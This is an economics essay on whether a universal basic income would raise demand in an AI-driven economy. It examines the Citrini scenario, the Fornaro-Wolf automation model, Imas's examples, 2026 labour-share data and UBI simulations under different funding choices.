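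"Running the economy hot" means keeping demand strong enough to draw in workers whom employers usually overlook. The years before the pandemic are the best recent example, and they suggest that policymakers should not rush to cool an economy when inflation is low. Running the economy hot is much riskier with inflation at 3.7%.

### What AI can supply quickly

Santens argues that spending on digital goods can't cause inflation because digital goods are "infinite", but this spending can indirectly raise the price of scarce goods. Selling another million copies of a song costs almost nothing, but the musicians and the streaming company may spend the money they receive on houses and restaurant meals.

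AI services also differ from songs because each answer from an AI model takes computing time and electricity, and a long task for an AI agent can take a lot of both.

Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, uses a standard equation for inflation that shows why this matters:

$$\pi_t = \lambda\chi\,\hat{y}_t + \lambda(\hat{w}_t + \hat{\tau}_t - \hat{a}_t) + \beta\,E_t\pi_{t+1}$$

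Inflation (π) depends on the output gap (ŷ), the cost of inputs relative to normal (ŵ), frictions such as costly finance (τ̂), firms' productivity (â), and expected future inflation. The parameter χ measures how steeply costs rise as firms produce more, λ how strongly higher costs raise prices, and β how much weight firms give to the future. Inflation can rise even when the output gap is negative if chips or electricity become expensive enough.

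AI could raise or lower χ. Better forecasting, maintenance and stock control would let firms increase production cheaply. But if firms come to depend on scarce chips, data centres and specialists, their costs will rise faster as they expand. Lenzu doesn't say which effect will be larger, but concludes that AI may make the output gap a less useful guide to inflation.

Electricity already has little unused capacity in part of the United States. PJM, which runs the power grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., pays power plants to commit to being available. The price in its auctions rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329 for 2026–27, the most its rules allowed, and its independent market monitor blamed data centres for much of the rise. Paying every household a basic income would not add power plants to that auction, though it might encourage companies to build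 more for later years.

Europe has a different energy shortage. War in the Middle East has disrupted oil and gas shipments, and gas cost more than three times as much in late October as in late February, according to the European Commission. Refineries are also a bottleneck, and diesel prices have doubled in a year. Data centres need power from this same strained energy system, though AI did not cause the shortage. Xinhua's *EU economy shows resilience, but inflation, risks cloud outlook* (2026) reports that foreign demand for parts used in AI and electrical infrastructure helped drive a recovery in EU exports. The AI boom is therefore also using up some European factory capacity.

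Some people are still out of work. American employment in finance has fallen by 129,000 since May 2025, while manufacturing has added 117,000 jobs since December 2025, including some in semiconductors, but a laid-off bank clerk can't quickly become a chip engineer. Data centres also need few permanent staff once they are running. Guan cites one in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, where an investment of $1.3 billion created 61 long-term jobs.

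An economy can have idle workers and scarce inputs at the same time, which a single output gap figure doesn't show. The effect of a UBI therefore depends partly on what people buy with it. Extra demand for haircuts could employ people who need work. Extra demand for childcare would require more trained carers, and extra demand for housing would run into a shortage of homes in many cities. AI can do little about either shortage until robots can care for children and build houses.

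### Slack now and capacity later

Giving people more money can raise output only if the economy has unused capacity when they spend it. Advocates often count capacity that AI has yet to add. In the invented town, suppose the factories are already making all they can, $100,000 of goods a week, and the owners are installing machines that will raise this to $120,000 in two years. Giving everyone cash today will only push up prices, because the machines aren't running yet. Once they are, the payment will help only if spending has grown less than capacity. If spending is still $100,000 a week, the town will have an output gap of about −17%, but if it has risen to $120,000, there will be no gap.

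How much AI will add to capacity is very uncertain. EPI compares two forecasts of how much it will add to American productivity growth over a decade, 0.15 percentage points a year from Daron Acemoglu and 1.5 from Goldman Sachs. After ten years, the economy's potential would be about 1.5% higher on the first forecast and 16% higher on the second. Both may be too low, because AI has advanced quickly since they were made. By comparison, the Congressional Budget Office expected the whole economy to grow by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036 (*The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides*, 2026).

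If potential is already growing faster than that, today's official gaps are too high. Something like this happened in the late 1990s. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, suspected that computers were raising productivity faster than the statistics showed, and he held off raising interest rates. Unemployment fell to about 4% without much inflation. In the third quarter of 2026, American output again grew much faster than employment. AI could be the reason, in which case the economy has more slack than the unemployment rate suggests. But one quarter is weak evidence, and Lenzu warns that firms may become less efficient for a while as they reorganise around AI.

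The economy could also have slack if the AI boom ends. EPI estimates that if share prices fell by a quarter, households would lose about $10 trillion of wealth and cut their spending by about $200 billion a year, or 0.65% of GDP. Companies would probably also build fewer data centres. Cash could then put idle capacity to use, but the cause of the slack would be overoptimism about AI's profits, and the shortfall might last only a few years.

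Strong demand can lead firms to build new capacity sooner. But a new data centre or power plant needs electricians, transformers and concrete before it produces anything. Until it opens, the firms building it compete with households spending their basic income for some of the same workers and materials.

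## Whether automation can leave too few buyers

Premise 2 is that machines stand idle because households spend too little, and that automation makes the shortfall worse. The best-known recent version of this idea is fictional. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published in February by the investment research firm Citrini (2026), is written as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their peak because AI works so well.

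### The Citrini scenario

In the memo, companies lay off office workers in 2026 and spend part of the savings on more AI. Profits rise at first. The laid-off workers find no job or take a worse one. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 to driving for Uber for $45,000. People who still have office jobs save more in case they lose theirs too. Firms that sell to consumers lose sales, so they buy more AI to cut costs and then lay off more people. Citrini calls this a feedback loop "with no natural brake".

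The lost jobs are well paid, so losing a small number of them reduces spending a lot. The memo puts the top 10% of earners at more than half of consumer spending, and supposes that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3% to 4%. In this scenario, the drop is delayed because people with savings can maintain their spending for two or three quarters. After that, loans to software companies go bad and lenders start to doubt that mortgages will be repaid. The scenario is close to Martin Ford's fear about high earners, but adds a financial crisis.

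The memo calls the underlying problem "Ghost GDP", meaning output that statisticians count but that "never circulates through the real economy". If a cluster of chips in North Dakota does the work of 10,000 people in Manhattan, the work still gets done, but the chips don't spend money on things like restaurant meals.

Citrini described this as a scenario, not a prediction. Brady (2026) calls the essay viral and names its authors as Citrini's founder, James Van Geelen, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah. The essay was one trigger for a sell-off in software shares. Those price falls are poor evidence for the argument about demand, because a software company's shares should fall if AI is about to take its customers, even if the whole economy is booming.

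For the same reason, a poll of finance experts in the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* doesn't settle much. The centre asked whether an AI productivity boom would substantially reduce the value of firms with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 61% of the answers were "uncertain", 29% disagreed and 10% agreed. One of the centre's economists, Anil Kashyap, did object to the scenario itself, arguing that large organisations can't change nearly as fast as the memo requires.

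### The reply from Say's law

Many of the replies were scathing. In *Good Things Are Good*, Barro thought it made little sense that too much productivity growth would cause a crash. In *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities thought the episode showed a general ignorance of macroeconomics.

The economist Brian Albrecht explained his objections most fully. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), he argues that "ghost GDP" cannot exist because every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of somebody's income. One of the memo's own examples illustrates this. A company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its workers have lost $30 million, but if its sales haven't changed, its AI suppliers have gained $15 million and its shareholders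 the other $15 million. The income has moved to new recipients, who will consume some of it and save the rest. Albrecht adds that savings finance investment. The memo itself describes technology companies spending $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres while consumers cut back.

He is right about the phrase, but the accounting rule holds at any level of output. In 1933 every dollar of American output was somebody's income, yet output was about a quarter lower than in 1929. Van Geelen and Shah could therefore drop "Ghost GDP" and keep most of their argument. If owners spend less of an extra dollar than workers do, firms sell less and produce less, and total income falls until it matches total spending.

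To rule this out, defenders of Say's law need something that turns the owners' extra saving into spending. Albrecht thinks prices would limit any shortfall in demand. If AI makes tax returns cheap, people have money left over for other things, and firms hire to supply them. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers for the next twenty years, even though the machines had been expected to eliminate tellers. The memo mentions the same history but argues that every new job in the past needed a human to do it.

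Albrecht also answers this with the theory of comparative advantage. Suppose AI is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at caring for patients. To provide the care a person could give in one hour, AI has to give up coding that would take a person ten hours, so it makes sense to leave the caring to people. The argument works as long as AI's time is scarce. It shows that people would have useful work, but not how much they would earn, and Albrecht accepts that pay might fall. Demand depends more on total wages than on whether everyone has work.

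Tyler Cowen's post on Marginal Revolution offers several more ways spending could hold up. Rapid progress would give people appealing new things to buy. Falling prices would make the money they already hold worth more (the Pigou effect), which would help even people who have lost their jobs. The Federal Reserve could create money, and others would invest it. Cowen thinks a liquidity trap, in which people hoard money however low interest rates go, would require very poor investment opportunities, and it is hard to see why firms would have nothing worth building during an AI boom.

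The Pigou effect is the weakest item on this list, because falling prices also make debts harder to repay. The jobless product manager may have $20,000 in the bank and a $600,000 mortgage. Her lender gains what she loses, but people deep in debt usually cut their spending by more than lenders raise theirs.

### A slump in which the accounts still add up

In Luca Fornaro and Martin Wolf's model, a slump occurs even though every dollar of output becomes income and saving always equals investment, as in Albrecht's accounting. Their paper matters more to premise 2 than the Citrini memo because it sets out the conditions under which automation would leave too few buyers.

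In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), firms make goods by carrying out many tasks. Machines can do a share *J* of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. Machines are cheaper wherever they can do the job, so firms automate every task they can. An advance in AI raises *J*. The form of the production function also makes *J* equal to the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, so the labour share is 1 − *J*.

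In the model, nine-tenths of the people are workers, who spend all their wages. The rest are capitalists, who own all the machines and earn no wages. Capitalists like holding wealth for its own sake, and they save a larger share of extra income as they get richer. Fornaro and Wolf take this assumption from research on how the top 1% of Americans save. Wages in dollars adjust slowly, so people can be out of work against their will. The economy has no foreign trade.

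Somebody has to buy everything that firms sell. Leaving aside the cost of changing investment quickly, which the full model includes, output *Y* is the sum of workers' consumption, capitalists' consumption and investment:

$$Y = (1-J)\,Y + C_k + I$$

Subtracting the workers' part from both sides and dividing by *J* gives

$$Y = \frac{C_k + I}{J}$$

Output therefore equals capitalists' consumption plus investment, divided by the capital share. In this economy, firms get back as sales every dollar they pay in wages, but they can earn profits only if capitalists consume or somebody invests. When *J* rises, more of each dollar of sales depends on that spending.

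This example uses invented numbers, not Fornaro and Wolf's, to illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose capitalists' consumption and investment total 40. At a capital share of 0.40, output is 40/0.40, or 100. If automation raises the capital share to 0.50 and capitalists' spending stays at 40, output falls to 80, even though the machines could now make more than before. Now suppose the government gives workers 10, which they spend, without causing anyone else to spend less.

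| | Capital share | Output | Workers' spending | Capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0.40 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| After automation | 0.50 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| With a transfer of 10 | 0.50 | 100 | 60 | 50 |

The transfer raises output by twice its own size, because workers spend half of each extra dollar of output in later rounds. Automation alone leaves capitalists' profit at 40, because they take a larger share of a smaller total. With the transfer, their profit rises to 50 because workers buy more.

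Output of 100 may still be too low. If automation has raised potential output to 110, reaching it would take a transfer of 15. The result also depends on nobody else spending less, since a tax that made capitalists cut their spending by 10 would cancel the whole effect.

### Why capitalists might not spend more

In the invented example, the fixed figure of 40 is an assumption. Fornaro and Wolf derive the same result from people's choices, provided that the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged. Capitalists' consumption depends on their wealth, which depends on how much income capital earns. A larger capital share raises that income and falling sales lower it by the same amount, so capitalists' consumption stays the same. Investment doesn't change either, because firms want more machines for the newly automated tasks but fewer machines overall when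 they expect fewer customers, and these two effects also offset each other.

Fornaro and Wolf then try more realistic numbers. The capital share rises from 40% to 43% over a few years, and potential output eventually grows by 10%. If the central bank does nothing, the formula implies that output ends up about 7% lower than before AI, and workers' consumption about 12% lower. If the central bank keeps everyone employed, output rises by the full 10% and workers consume about 4.5% more than before, despite their smaller share of income. Fornaro and Wolf call the calibration "highly speculative" and don't claim that a slump is the most likely outcome.

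Each firm in the model sensibly automates to cut its costs and win customers, but it ignores the customers that other firms lose when its former workers stop buying. Fornaro and Wolf call the result a paradox of productivity. In their model, spending on each firm's product moves in line with total spending, so if total spending falls by 20%, a firm that has cut its price by 10% still sells 11% fewer units. The Citrini memo describes the same problem in words, with companies making cuts that are rational individually but disastrous together.

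The model leaves out several things that would support demand. It has no new kinds of work for people, and AI doesn't speed up scientific discovery. Fornaro and Wolf say that the prospect of faster growth could lead firms to invest more and capitalists to consume more, in which case AI might raise demand. Workers in the model also spend all their income, whereas many real workers save through pension funds that own shares, so some of the income that moves from labour to capital eventually comes back to them.

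### What a central bank can do about it

Monetary policy can turn the slump into a boom. If firms trust the central bank to keep demand strong, they expect to sell what the new machines make, so they build the machines. In the simulation, they invest so heavily that the natural interest rate rises at first and falls below its starting level only later, once the machines are built. The expectation of later support, rather than an immediate rate cut, therefore helps most in the early years.

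The early years also bring inflation, even though the technology lowers costs. Fornaro and Wolf argue that Kevin Warsh, then in line to chair the Federal Reserve, overlooked automation's effect on the demand for labour when he said AI would push prices down. In their model, a worker's real wage equals the labour share times output per worker. If the labour share drops from 60% to 57%, real pay falls unless output per worker rises by more than 5%, and it rises slowly because the machines take time to build. Employers seldom cut wages in dollars, so prices have to rise faster than pay to keep everyone in work. Once productivity catches up, inflation settles slightly below target.

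A central bank that refuses to accept the extra inflation has to keep interest rates high, and people lose their jobs. An economy in this phase could have fast productivity growth, a weak job market and high inflation at the same time.

A UBI introduced then would give the unemployed money they need, but the extra spending would add to inflation that was already above target. Prices would also respond more sharply to spending than they used to, because machines would do more of the work and the cost of using them adjusts faster than wages do. Fornaro and Wolf prefer to subsidise employment during this period, which would lower firms' costs as well as support workers' incomes.

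A cash payment makes more sense at the later stage. Once the investment boom is over and workers receive a smaller share of income, the natural interest rate may fall to the zero lower bound. Output then stays below potential, as in Summers's account of secular stagnation. Firms invest less in response, so potential output falls too.

This result depends on where interest rates start. In the simulation that ends in a trap, government bonds pay a real return of 0.5% before AI arrives, which leaves hardly any room to cut rates. A country that starts with higher rates might go through the same automation without hitting the bound.

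### How output could shrink

Fornaro and Wolf credit Alex Imas with a variant of their idea. Imas wanted to know what it would take for very advanced AI to make the economy smaller. In the simplest version of his model there is no investment, so output is whatever people want to consume:

$$Y = \frac{\kappa_0}{1-m}$$

Here κ₀ is baseline consumption, which doesn't depend on current income, and *m* is the average MPC. Workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners spend 20. With a labour share of 60%, *m* is 0.62, and baseline consumption of 38 gives output of 100.

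Then AI cuts the labour share to 5% and prices fall by 30%. The average MPC drops to 0.235. Cheaper goods lead people to buy more, but Imas assumes they already have most of what they want, so baseline consumption rises only to 40. Output falls to about 52.

The assumption about wants matters more than the collapse in wages. According to the same formula, if baseline consumption rises only to 40, output shrinks once the labour share drops below about 57%, which is well short of a collapse in wages. If baseline consumption rises to 80, output stays at 100 even when workers earn nothing. So the result depends on how much more people buy when things get cheap. For any single product there is a limit. Imas notes that the price of artificial light has fallen by a factor of 40,000 since 1800, and nobody uses 40,000 times as much of it. But people have also started buying new kinds of things, such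 as air conditioning, foreign holidays and video games.

Including investment in the example could keep output from falling, since owners' savings might pay for new machines. In Imas's example, investment was 15% of output before AI and would have to exceed 50% afterwards to keep output at 100. If interest rates can't fall far enough to bring that about, output drops to about 37. This is lower than in the version without investment, because firms with few customers also stop investing.

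Imas ultimately doubts that his disaster scenario would happen. Even fast automation would probably be gradual, and people would keep some of the jobs that depend on physical presence, trust or legal responsibility. Owners would find new things to want, and firms would invest in supplying them. Governments would step in before GDP started falling. He finds it hard to believe that all of these checks would fail together.

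The point about governments is a strange reason for reassurance. If output holds up only because the state expands social insurance or pays everyone dividends, people are right to say that publicly funded customers will be needed to buy what AI produces.

Imas also describes a model in which output falls for the opposite reason, too little saving. In *Robots Are Us*, by Seth Benzell and colleagues, young people save part of their wages, and these savings pay for the economy's machines and buildings. When software lasts longer, fewer programmers are needed, so wages fall and the young save less. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8% and then drops to 4.2% below its starting level, while the capital stock shrinks by 65%. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology leaves people permanently better off. Giving households cash to spend would not help this economy, because it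 is short of machines rather than customers.

### Where the two sides part

Both sides can accept Fornaro and Wolf's arithmetic. In the invented example, when the capital share rises from 0.40 to 0.50, capitalists' consumption and investment together must rise from 40 to 50 to keep output at 100, or to 55 for output to reach a new potential of 110. Cowen and Albrecht expect this increase to happen more or less by itself, while Fornaro and Wolf think it might need help from the government or the central bank.

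They differ most over investment. Albrecht quotes a remark that investing in AI only makes sense if there is income to buy what AI produces. He uses it against Citrini because companies are investing enormous sums. But Fornaro and Wolf's slump depends on the same link. If firms expect customers to have less income, they invest less, and their pessimism proves correct. Current data centre construction shows that companies expect buyers, but that expectation could be wrong.

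The two sides disagree only partly about interest rates. Nobody in this argument thinks a central bank is powerless in ordinary times. Cowen thinks a liquidity trap is implausible when there is so much worth investing in, and Fornaro and Wolf would agree about the boom itself, since the natural rate rises during the boom in their simulation. The trap they describe would come after the boom, depending on how far the natural rate falls once the building is done and whether new technologies keep arriving that need more building.

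They also disagree about prices. Albrecht's reasoning about supply and demand works well for a single product such as tax returns, which get cheaper while the customers' incomes stay the same. It is less convincing when automation spreads across the whole economy, because the customers are also the people losing pay. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, full employment would return if wages adjusted at once. Wages do adjust eventually, which suggests that this kind of unemployment would be easier to avoid if automation took twenty years instead of three.

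The remaining question is how much the rich would spend. Fornaro and Wolf assume in their model that capitalists consume one extra cent a year for each extra dollar of wealth. Cowen imagines people going "crazy spending" on new inventions. There is good evidence that rich people save a lot of what they have now, but none on what they would do if they could buy twenty more years of healthy life.

### What the 2026 figures show

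American workers are receiving a smaller share of income, as the argument requires. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a labour share of 52.8% for the second quarter, compared with mostly 54% to 57% since 2010, according to Phillips. Corporate profits rose 9% in that quarter alone (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). On a broader measure, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers get less than half of national income (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). The shift of three percentage points in Fornaro and Wolf's simulation is well within the range of what has already happened.

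AI can't have caused most of this decline. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr dates its start to 2001, and GDN Online points to weaker unions and globalisation. AI may have contributed recently. Output grew by 1.7% in the second quarter while hours worked grew by only 0.3%, and Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) suggests early AI adoption as one of several possible explanations for the gap.

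Wages can rise even when the labour share falls. If output grows by 4% and total pay by 2%, the labour share goes down, but workers have more to spend.

Signs of too little spending are much harder to find, with unemployment low and GDP growing at an annual rate of more than 4% in the third quarter. AI investment explains some of that growth, but probably not most of it. Other kinds of spending must be rising too, unless AI's contribution is now several times the Economic Policy Institute's estimate for early 2025. However, GDP is a total, so many households could be cutting back while high earners with rising share portfolios spend more. That kind of growth could reverse quickly if share prices fell.

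The past 25 years provide a longer test. Crosby gives the labour share at the start of 2000 as 63.9%. If capitalists' consumption and investment had stayed constant since then, Fornaro and Wolf's formula would imply that output had fallen by nearly a quarter. American output has instead grown by more than half, so spending from some source must have far more than offset the implied fall. The formula is for a whole economy and this labour share covers only nonfarm businesses, but that can't account for so large a difference.

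Some of what filled the gap in demand was not very reassuring. Households borrowed heavily until 2007, governments ran large deficits, and the Federal Reserve twice cut its interest rate almost to zero. Fornaro and Wolf cite research by Sophia Cho and John Williams, who found that the natural interest rate and the labour share tend to move together. So the record from 2000 to 2021 looks much like the model with a central bank working hard to prevent the slump. It has looked different since then, because interest rates have risen while the labour share has kept falling.

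The model's inflationary early phase matches 2026 better, since productivity is growing, hiring is weak, and prices are rising faster than pay. But tariffs and expensive energy could have caused the same drop in real pay without AI, and an unemployment rate of 4.0% is low for a slump.

The Citrini memo places the recession in 2027, so its main forecast is still untested. It also predicted that investors would notice weak consumption in late 2026 and buy government bonds for safety, lowering the ten-year yield from 4.3% to 3.2% over four months. The actual yield was about 5.1% this autumn.

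## How the source of the money changes the effect on spending

In the invented economy with automation, a transfer of 10 raised output by 20, assuming nobody else spent less because of it. Whether others spend less depends on where the government gets the money. Premise 3, that cash raises total spending even after counting the effects of funding it, is true for only some sources of money.

### A payment of 100

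Suppose a government pays out 100 and the recipients spend 60 of it. If the government borrows the 100 from people who would otherwise have left it in the bank, total spending rises by 60. If it instead taxes people who would have spent 20 of the 100, their spending falls by 20, so the total rises by only 40. If the taxpayers would have spent 60, total spending stays the same and 60 of it shifts from the taxpayers to the recipients.

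Later rounds of spending multiply these amounts. Suppose that out of each extra dollar, people spend 50 cents, pay 30 cents in existing taxes and save 20 cents. The first 60 of spending then leads to another 30, then 15, and so on, adding up to 120. In general, the change in output is

$$\Delta Y = \frac{c_r B - c_t T}{1-c}$$

where *B* is the payment, *T* is the new tax, *c_r* and *c_t* are the shares that recipients and taxpayers would spend, and *c* is the share of extra income that people spend in later rounds.

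| Source of the 100 | First-round spending | Output after all rounds | Government deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing | +60 | +120 | +64 |
| Tax on people who would have spent 20 | +40 | +80 | −24 |
| Tax on people who would have spent 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With borrowing, the government gets back 36 in taxes on the extra 120 of output, so the deficit rises by 64 rather than the full 100 paid out. In the second row, the new tax covers the payment, and the government collects another 24 in taxes on the higher output.

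Newly created money has the same first-round effect on spending as borrowing, since households receive 100 either way. The effects can differ later because of interest and inflation.

The example assumes that firms have spare capacity and that the lenders had no better use for their money. If the 100 would otherwise have paid for a new factory, borrowing it reduces investment by 100, and total spending falls.

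### The Roosevelt Institute simulation

Nikiforos, Steinbaum and Zezza (2017) estimated these effects for the whole American economy in *Modeling the Macroeconomic Effects of a Universal Basic Income*. They wrote the study for the Roosevelt Institute, a left-leaning think tank, using a model from the Levy Economics Institute. In this model, output depends on how much households, firms, government and foreigners buy. The model tracks everyone's debts but has no equation for how much the economy can produce.

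The economists simulated three versions of the payment, each phased in over four years from 2017, and compared GDP after eight years with a forecast that had no UBI.

| Monthly payment | Yearly cost | GDP if borrowed | GDP if taxed, one spending rate for all | GDP if taxed, richer households spend less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 per child | $208 billion | +0.79% | about 0 | +0.27% |
| $500 per adult | $1,495 billion | +6.5% | about 0 | +1.65% |
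| $1,000 per adult | $2,990 billion | +12.56% | about 0 | +2.62% |

The zeros appear because the model treats all households as a single household, which gains nothing by paying itself. To get the last column, Nikiforos and colleagues added different spending rates by hand, from 90 cents of each extra dollar for the poorest fifth down to 30 cents for the richest 1%. They found no published estimates that fitted their income groups, so they chose rates that seemed consistent with several studies. The next section covers how much people have actually spent out of cash payments.

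As the payment grows, the tax-financed gain shrinks relative to the debt-financed one, from about a third of it for the child allowance to a fifth for the $1,000 payment. This is probably because large payments require taxes on people who aren't rich. Taxes on the top fifth alone can fund the child allowance. The $1,000 payment raises the average tax rate by 35 percentage points for the top 1% and by 11 points for the middle fifth, who would have spent most of that money. The new taxes would have to raise about 120% of what households were already paying in federal tax.

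In the tax-financed runs that allowed for different spending rates, the deficit fell by up to 1.4% of GDP. This is the same kind of gain as the 24 in the example.

### Eight years of slack

The most serious criticism of these results is that they assume the economy has idle capacity for the whole eight years. Nikiforos and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that GDP in 2016 was 14% below what the Congressional Budget Office had forecast a decade earlier. But that gap measures idle capacity only if the forecast was right about what the economy could produce.

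Later events partly support them. Unemployment was 4.4% when the study came out, and it fell by almost a percentage point by the end of 2019 without much inflation. So the economy had some slack, but by Okun's law it amounted to only about 2% of output, and a gain of 12.56% would have needed several times as much.

A commentary from the Niskanen Center, another think tank, lists further assumptions: that nobody works less, that larger deficits don't raise interest rates, and that the Federal Reserve doesn't respond to the extra demand. The last two matter a lot when the biggest payment adds about 9% of GDP to the deficit. The commentator is sympathetic to basic income but compares the argument to the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves. Nikiforos and colleagues acknowledge that their results would be quite different if the economy were near its potential output.

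A rival model, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, "found just the opposite effect," its director, Kent Smetters, told Knowledge at Wharton. The model's *Options for Universal Basic Income* projects that the same $6,000 a year per adult, also paid for by borrowing, would reduce GDP by 6.1% by 2027 and 9.3% by 2032.

*The Macroeconomic Effects of a UBI* (Chrisp, 2023) reviews nine modelling studies, including these two, and explains why they disagree. In the Penn Wharton model, people put their savings into government bonds instead of machines and buildings, so the services of that capital are 18% lower by 2032. People also work less. Prices and wages adjust until everything is sold, so there are no idle factories that extra spending could bring back into use. Borrowing is therefore the worst way to pay for a UBI in this model, where a payroll tax reduces GDP by only 1.7%, but the best way in the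 Roosevelt simulation.

Each team used a model that assumed whether the economy had slack, and neither tested that assumption. Chrisp finds that the choice of model generally affected the results more than the size of the payment or how the government funded it.

Even within one model, the source of the money can make a large difference. Geoff Crocker cites a British simulation by Cambridge Econometrics that allows for spare capacity. Chrisp reports that in this model, a payment of £1,224 a year funded with new money raised GDP by 2.5% after 15 years. A payment of £4,174 for working-age adults, funded by taxes and benefit cuts, raised it by only 0.4%.

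The effect on local demand also depends on what recipients buy. The poorest fifth of Scottish households spend heavily on goods with a lot of imported content. Because of this, in a model by the Fraser of Allander Institute, taxing better-off Scots to give these households more money barely changed total demand in Scotland. In the example of 100, recipients might still spend 60, but if 40 of that went on imports, local firms would receive only 20.

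### A campaign that used the wrong result

Andrew Yang, who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020, cited the Roosevelt study as evidence that his "freedom dividend" of $1,000 a month would make the economy grow. Abernathy and Wong (2019) replied for the institute in *When and How Unconditional Cash Can Grow the Economy* that the study had not tested his plan. Yang wanted to raise part of the money with a value-added tax, which shoppers pay, and to let the dividend replace some existing benefits.

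Requiring people to give up existing benefits for a dividend and funding it with a value-added tax would both weaken its effect on spending. Someone who gives up $700 of benefits for a $1,000 dividend has only $300 more to spend, and the tax takes back some of that when they spend it.

Abernathy and Wong add that one could make the same growth argument for other public spending, such as cutting carbon emissions or cancelling student debt. Their study was not designed to test which would work best.

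### Paying for a basic income and funding it

Some advocates think a government that issues its own currency can avoid the choice between taxing and borrowing. Their ideas come from functional finance, which the economist Abba Lerner developed in the 1940s. Lerner thought a government should set its taxes and borrowing to keep people in work and prices stable, whatever that did to the budget balance. On this view, taxes are meant to reduce people's spending, which leaves goods and workers available for other uses. Modern Monetary Theory, which Scott Santens relies on, is the best-known form of functional finance today.

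People have used the theory to argue both that a UBI needs no taxes and that it would ruin the currency. The second argument is that money has value because people have to work for it, so giving it to everyone would lead people to quit their jobs, and wages and prices would spiral upwards.

Karl Widerquist rejects both extremes. A full UBI without new taxes would add $2 trillion to $6 trillion a year to spending power in what was then a $20 trillion economy. That is far more than the idle capacity in any normal year, and other public programmes could use the same capacity. But a spiral would occur only if too many people gave up work, and we can't use monetary theory to predict whether they would. Widerquist would start with a small payment and raise it gradually to find out.

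Sawyer (2024), in *Macroeconomic Observations on Paying for and Funding Universal Basic Income*, distinguishes paying for a UBI from funding it, two questions that are often confused. A government *pays for* a UBI when its central bank credits people's bank accounts, which it can always do at almost no cost. *Funding* has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this debate, and describes where the money has ended up by the end of the year. Some has come back as taxes, and somebody must hold the rest as government bonds or money.

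In an economy without foreign trade, this gives the equation

$$G - T = S - I$$

Government spending (*G*) minus taxes (*T*) equals private saving (*S*) minus private investment (*I*). In the borrowing example, the deficit rose by 64. Private saving also rose by 64, because recipients saved 40 of their payment and people saved another 24 out of the extra 120 of output.

This is only accounting, and it holds in booms and slumps alike. It becomes useful once there is a limit on output.

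### How large an untaxed payment can be

Suppose the economy starts below capacity, with values marked 0. The government introduces a UBI with a net cost of *U* and leaves tax rates alone. Output rises until the economy reaches full capacity, with values marked by a star. Before and after, the accounts are

$$G_0 - T_0 = S_0 - I_0$$

$$G_0 + U - T^* = S^* - I^*$$

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the largest UBI that the government can introduce without raising tax rates:

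$$U_{max} = (T^* - T_0) + \left[(S^* - I^*) - (S_0 - I_0)\right]$$

The first part is the extra tax revenue the government collects at full capacity. The second is the rise in net private saving, which is saving minus investment.

Suppose output is 4% below potential, and the government collects 30% of any extra output in tax. Closing the gap would raise revenue by 1.2% of GDP. If net private saving also rises by 1% of GDP, the ceiling on the payment is 2.2% of GDP. In today's US economy, that would be roughly $2,500 a year for each adult, or a little over $200 a month.

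The ceiling is higher if people save more of the payment, but the government then has to hand out more money to get the same increase in output. With the spending habits in the example of 100, filling the same 4-point gap would take a payment of 3.3% of GDP.

Most official estimates put the United States at about full employment in 2026. If they are right, every dollar of a new UBI has to come from higher taxes or cuts to other spending, because at full employment there is no extra output to tax and saving will not rise further.

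Sawyer argues that creating new money doesn't raise the limit on how much UBI a deficit can fund. He is responding to Crocker, who argues that "debt-free" money from the central bank would make a meaningful UBI affordable. The government's deficit still has to equal net private saving, and creating money instead of selling bonds only changes what savers hold. It can save the government some interest, though many central banks pay interest on the reserves that commercial banks keep with them. If people don't want to hold that much money, they will try to spend it, which causes problems once the economy is at capacity.

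Quantitative easing, which advocates sometimes cite, has quite a different effect on spending from a UBI. After the 2008 crisis, central banks created huge sums this way and used them to buy bonds. A pension fund that sold a $1 million bond got $1 million in cash and was no richer than before, apart from any rise in the bond's price. A household that receives a UBI is richer by the full amount because it gives up nothing in return.

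### Why the room doesn't last

Saving and investment both swing with the business cycle, so the room for a payment not funded by taxes changes too. A government that used all of that room in a slump would have to raise taxes or cut the payment in the recovery. This kind of funding therefore suits a temporary stimulus better than an income people are supposed to rely on for years.

Debt is a further problem. If a government runs a deficit of *x*% of GDP every year before paying interest, its debt eventually settles at

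$$\frac{x}{g-r}$$

where *g* is the growth rate and *r* is the interest rate. With a deficit of 2.2% and growth one percentage point above the interest rate, debt settles at 220% of GDP. If the interest rate is higher than growth, it never settles. The Congressional Budget Office's growth forecast of 1.8% plus 2% inflation comes to 3.8%, while new ten-year American bonds paid around 5.1% this autumn. Much of the government's debt is older and cheaper, but it will have to replace that debt as it matures.

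Sawyer concludes that governments should introduce a UBI with enough taxes to cover it, and decide separately how big a deficit the economy needs. If demand is too low, a larger deficit can raise it whether or not the country has a UBI. This weakens the demand argument for a UBI, since output in the borrowing example rises because the government runs a deficit, and a UBI is only one way to run one.

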